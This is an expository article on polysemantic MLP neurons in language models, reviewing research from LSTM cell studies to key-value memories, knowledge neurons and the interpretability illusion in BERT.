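# Polysemantic MLP neurons in language models before dictionary learning

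## What is an MLP neuron, and what would it mean to read one?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons are common in transformer language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they hindered early attempts to explain these models one neuron at a time. These attempts were part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow, often in the hope of catching unsafe behaviour that testing a model's outputs would miss.

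Most of the evidence on these neurons dates from 2020 to 2022. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues reported a large search in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* in May 2023. That autumn, new results with sparse autoencoders drew interest away from single neurons. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's internal activity into a larger set of learned features.

### The MLP layer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Inside a transformer, each position in the sequence has its own vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token),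 and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities.

The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called feed-forward layers) process each position separately. If x is the residual stream at one position, an MLP layer computes

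a = σ(W_in x + b_in)

MLP(x) = W_out a + b_out

and adds MLP(x) back to x. Here W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; another is GeLU, a smooth relative of it. The formula leaves out LayerNorm, an operation that rescales x to a standard size before the layer uses it.

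The hidden vector a usually has four times as many entries as x, which is why MLP layers hold most of the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count 8d² entries in a block's two MLP matrices and 4d² in its attention matrices, where d is the width of the residual stream, so the MLP holds two thirds of the total. In the 16-layer model they studied, d is 1,024, so each layer has about 8.4 million MLP weights and 4.2 million attention weights. Each layer also has 4,096 hidden entries, or 65,536 across the whole model.

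Each of those hidden entries, measured just after σ, is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for these values and "unit" or "dimension" for entries of any other vector. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Geva and colleagues write about memory cells and hardly use the word "neuron".

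A neuron has two sets of weights. Its row of W_in determines which residual-stream vectors activate it. Its column of W_out is a fixed vector, w, that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The layer's output is therefore a plain sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + b_out

Because of this sum, one neuron's contribution is well defined. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that many newer models use variants of the layer, such as the gated version in Llama 3 or the mixture-of-experts version in DeepSeek-V3. Geva's group and Gurnee's group both studied the plain version.

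### Why neurons and not the residual stream

The residual stream is also a list of numbers that a researcher could try to interpret one by one, but its coordinates are arbitrary, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the stream holds (5, 0) for some text, and a neuron in the next layer has input weights (2, 1). The neuron receives 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. Now rotate the plane by about 53 degrees. The stream becomes (3, 4), the neuron's weights become (0.4, 2.2), and the neuron still receives 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10. Applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's output unchanged, even though information that was in the first coordinate is now spread across both.

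Inside the MLP layer, rotating the coordinates and later rotating back does change the result, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have the values (5, −5) before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns these into (5, 0). If we first rotate (5, −5) to (7, 1), both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (5, −5). Researchers say that the hidden layer, unlike the residual stream, has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture singles out one set of coordinates, the neurons.

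Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, then applied a random rotation to every matrix that touches the stream. The model's prediction error barely changed. However, the stream's axes are not quite arbitrary after ordinary training. In an ordinary model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 that reached extreme values, which random axes would not produce. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models trained with rotations built into the stream performed just as well, so the special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

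A privileged basis makes a model's features more likely to align with its neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units*.

### Features, and neurons that respond to several

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is in French or that it has just named a politician. The field has not agreed on a stricter definition. Gurnee and colleagues settle for an interpretable property that most people would recognise. Chris Olah finds that kind of definition too human-centred, since it excludes anything a network may represent that people do not understand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, he prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, or as the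 things that would ideally each get their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. He also considers the widest definition, any function of the input, but finds it unsatisfactory because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". More recently, Barez and colleagues have used "concept" for the unit of information and "feature" for the structure in the model's activations that predicts the concept and affects behaviour connected with it.

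A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. The best-known polysemantic example comes from InceptionV1, a vision model that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the neuron might be detecting something subtle that these pictures share, such as a certain curve or shine, they used feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained recognisable whiskers and cats' eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Elhage and colleagues (2022) concede that some deep commonality is still possible for this neuron, but find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

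A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads that fires whichever way the head faces, and Olah and colleagues count this as a single feature with several cases. Where one feature ends and the next begins depends partly on judgement and partly on what the judge knows. A reader's comment on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) describes a hypothetical direction in a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system, rising both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics would call it polysemantic. Any count of polysemantic neurons is therefore somewhat uncertain.

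Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is the leading hypothesis to explain it. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This would produce polysemantic neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, and the first feature produces the activations (3, 1) while the second produces (1, 3). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons. A later layer can separate the two features exactly, since three times the first activation minus the second gives 8 for the first feature and 0 for the second. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this general kind of misalignment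 between features and neurons as one of several other causes of polysemantic neurons, though its author expects superposition to account for a substantial part of what researchers see. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Why anyone wanted readable neurons

A trained model's weights describe its computation completely, but understanding them requires knowing what the activations represent. Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's variables. A line such as y = x + 5 is uninformative until the reader knows what x and y stand for, and the same is true of a weight, which records that one quantity rises or falls with another.

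In a transformer, the link between two neurons in different layers runs through the residual stream. Its strength is the product of the first neuron's output vector and the second neuron's input weights, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight in their 2021 paper. If the first neuron detects French text and the second detects French place names, a large positive virtual weight is easy to understand. If each neuron has five unrelated meanings, that one weight represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately. Olah and colleagues made this calculation for vision models to explain why polysemantic neurons are such an obstacle to tracing how a network computes.

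A model's computation can sometimes be described without interpreting its intermediate vectors. The 2021 paper dealt mainly with small transformers that had attention layers and no MLP layers. Much of the computation in these models is linear, so multiplying their matrices together gives a description of the model as a set of paths from input tokens to output tokens. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this. The MLP layers can't be ignored either, because they hold two thirds of the parameters and many attention heads depend on them.

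The hidden vector therefore had to be broken into parts. A space of thousands of dimensions is far too large to explore point by point, but thousands of separately meaningful parts could be studied one at a time. Neurons were the natural candidates because the privileged basis already picked them out. The 2021 paper gave another reason for optimism: the layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, which should leave less need for features to share neurons. However, it reported that few interpretable neurons had been found.

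### Three ways to read a neuron

Reading a neuron means finding a short, testable description of what it does. In the most common method, a researcher runs the model over a large text dataset, records the neuron's activation on every token, and collects the passages where it is highest, known as the top activating examples. Geva and colleagues did this for every prefix of every sentence in their model's training data, so "I love dogs" yielded three measurements, one after each word. People then looked for what the strongest passages had in common. For one neuron in layer 13, the passages ended partway through a time range, as in a sentence listing a building's opening hours. For another, in layer 16, the passages were about television programmes.

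A second method is to examine the neuron's output vector. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely when it fires. This requires no text, and the result can be checked against the first method. For one neuron in layer 15 of Geva and colleagues' model, the top-scoring token was "each", which was also the next word in 68% of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. The calculation captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. In the last MLP layer that is the whole effect, but a neuron in an earlier layer also changes the input to later layers, and its output vector may mean little when converted to token scores.

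Ablation is the third method, and the only one that interferes with the model. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at zero, or at its average over a dataset, runs the model again and measures how much the predictions change. Setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's contribution entirely, but if the activation is rarely near zero, this can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Using the average avoids most of that problem and removes only the part of the activation that varies with the text. Barez and colleagues include this kind of test in their definition of a polysemantic neuron. The neuron must activate strongly on two concepts, and interventions on it must change behaviour associated with both, whereas earlier usage required only the activations.

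Work on vision models had set a high standard of evidence for reading a neuron. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They collected photographs that activated the neurons and generated images to do the same. They drew artificial curves, and rotated real ones until one neuron stopped firing and the next in the series started. They traced the weights leading into and out of the neurons, and set weights by hand to build their own curve detectors, which behaved much like the originals. They still allowed that the neurons might also respond to some rare stimulus they had missed. Some of these tests carry over to language models, but the rotation test does not, because a sentence has no orientation to vary.

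## What did the first studies of neurons in language models find?

Researchers studied individual neurons in language models several years before anyone examined the MLP layers of transformers. These early studies looked at recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and carry a memory vector from each step to the next. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM has no transformer-style MLP layers, so "neuron" in these studies means one entry of the memory vector or of the hidden vector that the network computes from it. An LSTM updates each memory entry with separate gates, so these entries form a privileged basis much as MLP neurons do.

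### Readable cells in recurrent networks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time and looked for recognisable behaviour. One cell started high after each line break and decayed with every character, so its value indicated the length of the line so far. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation cell kept track of a quote about 230 characters long, even though training passed error signals back through only 100 characters.

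In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interpretable.

The best-known neuron of this period is the sentiment unit that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. When they fitted a classifier to its final memory vector, they noticed that a single unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They inferred that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated new reviews. Setting it to +1 produced favourable reviews and setting it to −1 produced unfavourable ones, although some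 of the unfavourable reviews contained positive sentences.

Donnelly and Roegiest later disputed the inference in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. When they retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron as an input, accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on a set of shorter review sentences rose slightly. On the shorter set they also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the network, and one neuron held a compact version of it. They didn't alter the language model itself, so their results don't contradict the finding that the neuron influences what the model writes. But the results mean that a readable neuron for a concept may be only one of many places where the network represents that concept.

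### Ranking neurons

Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT replaced browsing with systematic search, mostly in LSTMs built for machine translation. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the network's hidden vector. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. Its training minimised

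−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where θ stands for the weights. The λ₁ term penalises their absolute values, which pushes the classifier to use few neurons. The λ₂ term penalises their squares, which encourages it to share weight among neurons that carry the same information.

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked neurons together held a quarter of the classifier's weight for each property. The names of months took only a couple of neurons, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen. Low-ranked neurons also carried information. For English parts of speech in the translation model, a classifier retrained on the top tenth of neurons reached 89.1% accuracy, and one retrained on the bottom tenth still reached 80.6%. Giving every word its most frequent tag would have scored 91.6%, so the classifiers may have relied largely on word identity.

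The words that activated each neuron most strongly mostly fit together, with a few exceptions. The ten strongest words for the month neuron were nine months and "presidential". The list for a negation neuron included "no", "nor" and "none", but also "appeal". Dalvi and colleagues did not investigate these exceptions, and lists of ten words are too short to tell whether they reflect a second meaning.

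Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked neurons without using labels. They trained 18 models and assumed that an important neuron would have a counterpart in other models, so one of their scores was a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model. In an English–Spanish model with 500 neurons, setting the top 50 to zero lowered the BLEU score, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

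Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Another neuron, in an English–Arabic model, was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". It was also weakly positive on nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", which end in "s" as many present-tense verbs do. Bau and colleagues regarded this as an error in a tense detector, but one could also describe the neuron as responding to both the present tense and a final "s". They changed the tense, number or gender of translations by altering individual neurons, with varying success.

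*What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (Xin, Lin and Yu, 2019) reported a clearer case of neurons with several roles. It studied an LSTM with only 50 neurons that gave each word in a text one of nine labels. Eight labels marked the first word or a later word in the name of a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous thing, and the ninth marked words outside any name. A neuron's contribution to a label was its activation multiplied by its weight for that label. Its sensitivity to a label was its average contribution on words that received the label, minus its average contribution on all other words.

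Neuron 10 scored 1.05 for the first word of a miscellaneous name and less than 0.2 for every other label. Neuron 17 scored 1.17 for the first word of a place name and 1.29 for the later words of a miscellaneous name. Neuron 7 scored no more than 0.10 for any label. When Xin and colleagues switched off neurons one after another, removing neuron 38 reduced accuracy on the first words of place names and the later words of organisations' names.

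In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) describe neurons like these as polysemous. The evidence does not quite support that description, because the labels are the network's outputs, and a neuron might support two labels by detecting a single property of the text relevant to both. Xin and colleagues could only speculate about what their neurons detected. The network also had more neurons than labels, so each label could in principle have had its own neuron.

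### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

In December 2020 Geva and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the MLP layers of a transformer. They proposed treating each layer as a memory with one key-value pair per neuron. The key, kᵢ, is the neuron's row of input weights, and the value, vᵢ, is its output vector. Ignoring the offset, the neuron's activation on an input x is ReLU(x · kᵢ), and the layer adds vᵢ multiplied by this activation to the residual stream.

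The product x · kᵢ is large when the residual-stream vector x points in the same direction as the key. The key therefore detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value is what the neuron contributes when that pattern is present. In an illustration from the paper, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" the most likely next word.

The comparison is with an earlier design called a neural memory, which also multiplies an input by a set of keys and returns a weighted sum of values. A neural memory applies a softmax to the products, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so a stronger match for one key reduces the weights of the others. An MLP layer doesn't have this constraint, so a thousand of its neurons can be strongly active on the same token, or none.

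Any MLP layer fits this description, even one with random weights, because the description only gives the layer's weights new names. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model's keys detect patterns that people recognise.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles containing over 100 million tokens. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence prefixes from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in natural language processing read the prefixes, wrote down every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25, and marked which prefixes contained it. They also classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word or phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic. Each neuron had only one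 annotator.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, the prefixes for one neuron in the first layer all ended in "substitutes", whether the sentence was about football or wartime equipment. From layer 10 upwards, semantic patterns were more common. One neuron in layer 10 responded to statements that something is part of a group, such as a person in a delegation or a film in a top-ten list.

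A second experiment that didn't rely on human judgement also supported the difference between layers. For each of 1,600 neurons, Geva and colleagues deleted a single token from each of the 50 prefixes that activated it most and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token generally changed the activation more than deleting the first. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which is expected if neurons there respond to the topic of a passage more than to its final word.

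### Do several patterns mean several meanings?

Geva and colleagues took these results as evidence that MLP neurons are interpretable. But 3.6 patterns per neuron is also roughly what one would expect if most neurons were polysemantic. They did not ask the students whether the patterns found for a neuron were related to each other, so the results cannot show which interpretation is right.

Some of these patterns were clearly related. A neuron in layer 6 received the description "military, ends with 'base' or 'bases'", which combines a semantic pattern with a shallow one. Its prefixes mention bases held by troops or attacked by aircraft, so a reader could reasonably say the neuron represents a single feature, military bases, even though it counts as two patterns.

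The paper prints all 25 prefixes for only one neuron, from layer 5, and this example shows that the count can be too high or too low. The annotator found two patterns: 21 of the prefixes end in the word "press", and four concern the press or the news. These patterns overlap heavily, since three prefixes belong to both. But "press" also appears in several senses, with some sentences about pressing a button, others about journalists, and one about a wrestling move. Whether that makes the neuron polysemantic depends on whether the feature is the word or its meaning.

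Three prefixes contain neither pattern. Two of them end in "switched", including one about a quarterback at Michigan, and neither has an obvious connection with the press. This could be a second, unrelated meaning, but two examples fell short of the threshold of three. The figure of 3.6 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of separate concepts per neuron.

The threshold rests on the argument that three sentences drawn at random would be unlikely to share a pattern. This is plausible for a repeated final word but less convincing for broad topics, because a reader who is free to choose the description can often find something that three Wikipedia sentences out of 25 have in common. Having the students also annotate random sets of prefixes would have shown how often this happens. Each neuron had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be measured either.

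Another problem is that the students saw little of each neuron's activity. In a separate sample of 4,000 prefixes, Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical prefix. The average neuron must then be active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or roughly ten million in a dataset of this size. The students saw only the 25 that activated each neuron most strongly, and Bolukbasi and colleagues later showed with BERT, another transformer, that such extreme selections can mislead.

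These activity levels also don't fit easily with the idea that each neuron detects one narrow pattern. A neuron that responded only to time ranges would be inactive on nearly all text. Either the neurons respond to much more than the patterns in their strongest examples, or many of their activations are too weak to matter. The measurement counted any activation above zero, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

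### From single neurons to a prediction

Geva and colleagues tested the other half of their proposal, that a neuron's value predicts what comes after the pattern its key detects. They converted each value into token scores with the unembedding matrix and took the highest-scoring token as the neuron's prediction. They compared this prediction with the token that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly.

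In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. The rate of agreement rose from layer 11, but even in the best layer only 3.5% of neurons had a match. That is still thousands of times better than chance, which would give about 0.0004% with a vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens. The test is strict, since the tokens must be identical and near-synonyms don't count.

Predictions were more accurate for the 100 neurons whose values gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token followed at least one of the 50 prefixes that activated the neuron most strongly. A few neurons matched closely. One in layer 15 predicted "part", which came next in 92% of its top prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Other matches were weaker, such as a neuron in layer 12 that predicted "jail" and was right in only 4% of cases. Geva and colleagues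 suggest that the lower layers fail this test because they represent information in a different form from the output.

Even a neuron with a clear prediction rarely determines what its layer predicts. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active at once, so roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons contribute to its output. Geva and colleagues converted each layer's summed output into token scores in the same way. In every layer they examined, the output's top token did not match the top token of any neuron in that layer in at least about 68% of examples.

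For example, suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of "river" and 4 to the score of "bank", while another adds 5 to "money" and 4 to "bank". Each neuron raises the score of a different word the most, but together they add 8 to "bank" and 5 to each of the other two words. The cases where at least one neuron did share the layer's prediction were mostly simple. The predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of them, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%.

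The layer's prediction in turn has little influence on the model's. The residual stream already has a top-scoring token when it reaches each MLP layer, and in most cases that token stays on top even though the layer scores a different one highest. When the top token does change, the new one is usually a third token that neither the stream nor the layer scored highest. Geva and colleagues conjecture that the layer sometimes works as a veto, lowering the score of the top token so that another one replaces it.

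A layer of perfectly monosemantic neurons would also add up hundreds of contributions, because a sentence has many properties at once, such as its language, topic, grammar and last word. The result could therefore occur without polysemantic neurons, but it does limit how much anyone can learn from a single neuron. A correct description of one neuron explains a small part of one layer's output, and a full explanation requires correct descriptions of hundreds of neurons on every token. Researchers have still continued to treat these key-value pairs as serious candidates for units of analysis, and a benchmark compared them with sparse autoencoder features as late as 2025.

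### Knowledge neurons

Few researchers followed up on MLP neurons at first. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023), a survey of papers from the main conferences on AI and language processing between 2018 and 2022, found seven relevant ones. Several studies from these years were optimistic. They aimed to find the neurons behind a particular behaviour and change it, which does not require a complete description of each neuron.

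In the most influential of these studies, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in 2021 for an MLP neuron that expresses a fact. They gave BERT, a transformer that fills in blanked-out words, sentences whose missing word completed a fact, such as the capital of a country. They adopted the view of MLP layers as key-value pairs and hypothesised that these pairs store factual knowledge.

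Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the neurons for a given fact. This method raises neurons' activations in small steps from zero to their actual values and measures, at each step, how sensitive the probability of the correct answer is to each neuron. The sum of a neuron's measurements is its attribution score. Because a high score might reflect the wording of the sentence, Dai and colleagues repeated this with different sentences expressing the same fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on a large enough share of them. Sajjad and colleagues recount that Dai's team then altered these neurons and was able to update or erase particular facts.

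Suau and colleagues had taken a similar approach with GPT in 2020. They searched for neurons whose activation predicted the presence of a concept, such as a particular sense of an ambiguous word. Manipulating these neurons steered the model towards writing about a chosen topic.

The method of Dai and colleagues shows that a neuron matters for a fact, which is stronger evidence of the neuron's effect than a list of its top activating examples. But it does not show what else the neuron does. A neuron could contribute to the answer about a capital city and also respond to unrelated subjects, and its attribution score for the capital would be the same. Sajjad and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of attribution methods, which identify neurons that are important for a prediction but not the concepts those neurons have learned. Editing a polysemantic neuron to change one fact could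 therefore disturb the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In 2022 Geva, Caciularu and colleagues studied the values again in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They read each value's highest-scoring tokens as a group, rather than comparing only the top token with the next word of a text. They argued that these groups often form concepts people can recognise, and that an MLP layer builds its prediction by promoting many such concepts at once. They also used this idea to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half, by strengthening selected values.

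On this view, a neuron with mixed inputs can still be useful to a reader, because its output vector is fixed and always promotes the same tokens. But a readable output doesn't make the neuron monosemantic, since a neuron that promotes legal terms might do so after several unrelated kinds of text.

Niu, Liu and colleagues criticized the claim about facts more sharply in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), concluding that it was an oversimplification at best. They found that the same editing methods could also change how a model handled grammar, such as the agreement between a determiner and its noun. These methods may therefore be finding patterns that make certain words more likely, whether or not a fact is involved. The researchers accepted that MLP weights store complex, interpretable patterns, but argued that these patterns do not amount to knowledge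 and that an account of how models recall facts must also include the attention layers.

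## Do a neuron's strongest examples show what it responds to?

Most people who interpreted neurons in language models, including the students who annotated them for Geva and colleagues, worked from top activating examples. This method assumes that a neuron detects whatever its strongest examples have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this assumption in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (April 2021) and found that the common theme often changed when they took the examples from a different collection of texts.

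They ran sentences through the 12-layer base version of BERT. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's 768-coordinate output vector at the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence. In this study, "neuron" means one of the vector's coordinates, not an entry in an MLP layer's hidden vector.

### One neuron, several themes

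Neuron 221's strongest examples differed between datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, the strongest examples reported dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of online novels, they described characters taking a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions would probably have called it a song-title neuron.

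Bolukbasi and colleagues studied 624,712 sentences from four corpora, including a random sample of Wikipedia. They picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, which are vectors that mix all 768 coordinates in random proportions. As a control, they drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, meaning any property that at least three of the ten sentences had in common, such as topic or similar length. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top activating or random.

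| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found a pattern | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.80 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.05 |

After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average may come from very few neurons. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so the figure seems to be the number of sets of sentences, and several sets could belong to the same neuron.

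The random sentences provide the control that Geva and colleagues lacked. Individual annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 judgements of random sets, about a third. Geva's students had 25 prefixes to find a match in, rather than ten, so some of the patterns they reported were probably coincidences too.

### Why the themes change

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

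Each corpus is a narrow sample of English. A simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space. The same direction can therefore have unrelated top-scoring sentences in different corpora. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, with questions about songs near (6, 1) and sentences about dated events near (1, 6), and a direction scores each sentence by adding its coordinates. Both groups score about 7, so each can rank highest in its own corpus.

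This explains why the themes differ, but not why the top sentences share a theme in the first place. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so if one question about song lyrics lies far out along some direction, its neighbours probably do too. The top ten will then look coherent even if songs do not become steadily more common along that direction. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are close to zero, so they only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local clusters.

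A few unusual sentences also recurred among the top examples. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10%.

The annotators contributed as well. Six people took part, and the number of patterns they reported ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

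Individual neurons still carry some consistent information. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted the words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily from group to group in all four corpora. Chance would produce such a trend 1.7% of the time in one corpus, and almost never in all four. The words with the most trends were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "she". Reading ten sentences would not reveal a gradual change in their frequency.

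### A test that random directions pass

The result for random directions is a more serious problem than the changing themes. If themes only varied between corpora, a researcher could examine more corpora and write a longer description of each neuron. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, with as many sentences in each pattern, and there is no reason to think that BERT uses a randomly chosen direction for anything. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found a real unit of the model's computation, unless a study shows that neurons do better than random directions.

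Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reported the same thing for image networks. The pictures that scored highest along a random direction seemed to share properties just as clearly as those that most activated a single unit. They concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole and not in individual units. *Network Dissection* (2017) later found the opposite with a more demanding measure. It counted how many distinct visual concepts matched a unit in an image network, and found that the count fell as the network's coordinates were rotated further. Units can therefore differ from random directions even when top examples fail to show it.

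Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT's sentence vector, which is part of the residual stream. Coordinates in the residual stream are nearly arbitrary, so it is unsurprising that these coordinates did no better than random directions. MLP neurons have a privileged basis and might do better on the same test. They also have a separate activation on every token, whereas the study used one vector for a whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurred there too, but they left earlier layers and individual tokens to future work.

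Later writers have often missed this limit. Vijayakumar includes the paper in a survey of feed-forward layers, as if it had studied the neurons in those layers. The paper's figures of 80% and 2.5 do not measure how polysemantic MLP neurons are. But its warning about method still applies to MLP neurons, because narrow corpora, clusters of similar texts and eager annotators can mislead anyone who relies on top examples.

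### What the strongest examples leave out

Top examples also show only the extreme end of a neuron's activity, a weakness that even an ideal corpus would not fix. Ten questions, for example, are 0.006% of the Quora corpus.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect its strongest examples account for in ResNet-50, a vision model. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the model's accuracy and prediction error changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 100 for 1.5%. Strong activations mattered more than average ones, but the top tenth of images still accounted for only 31%. A neuron can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in one of the last layers responded to snow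 and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is general in language models, and that different ranges of one neuron's activation correspond to different concepts. Their "neurons" are again coordinates of a layer's output vector, mostly in the second-to-last layer, rather than MLP neurons. They recorded activations on texts with known categories, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or technology. Within each category, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often had different centres.

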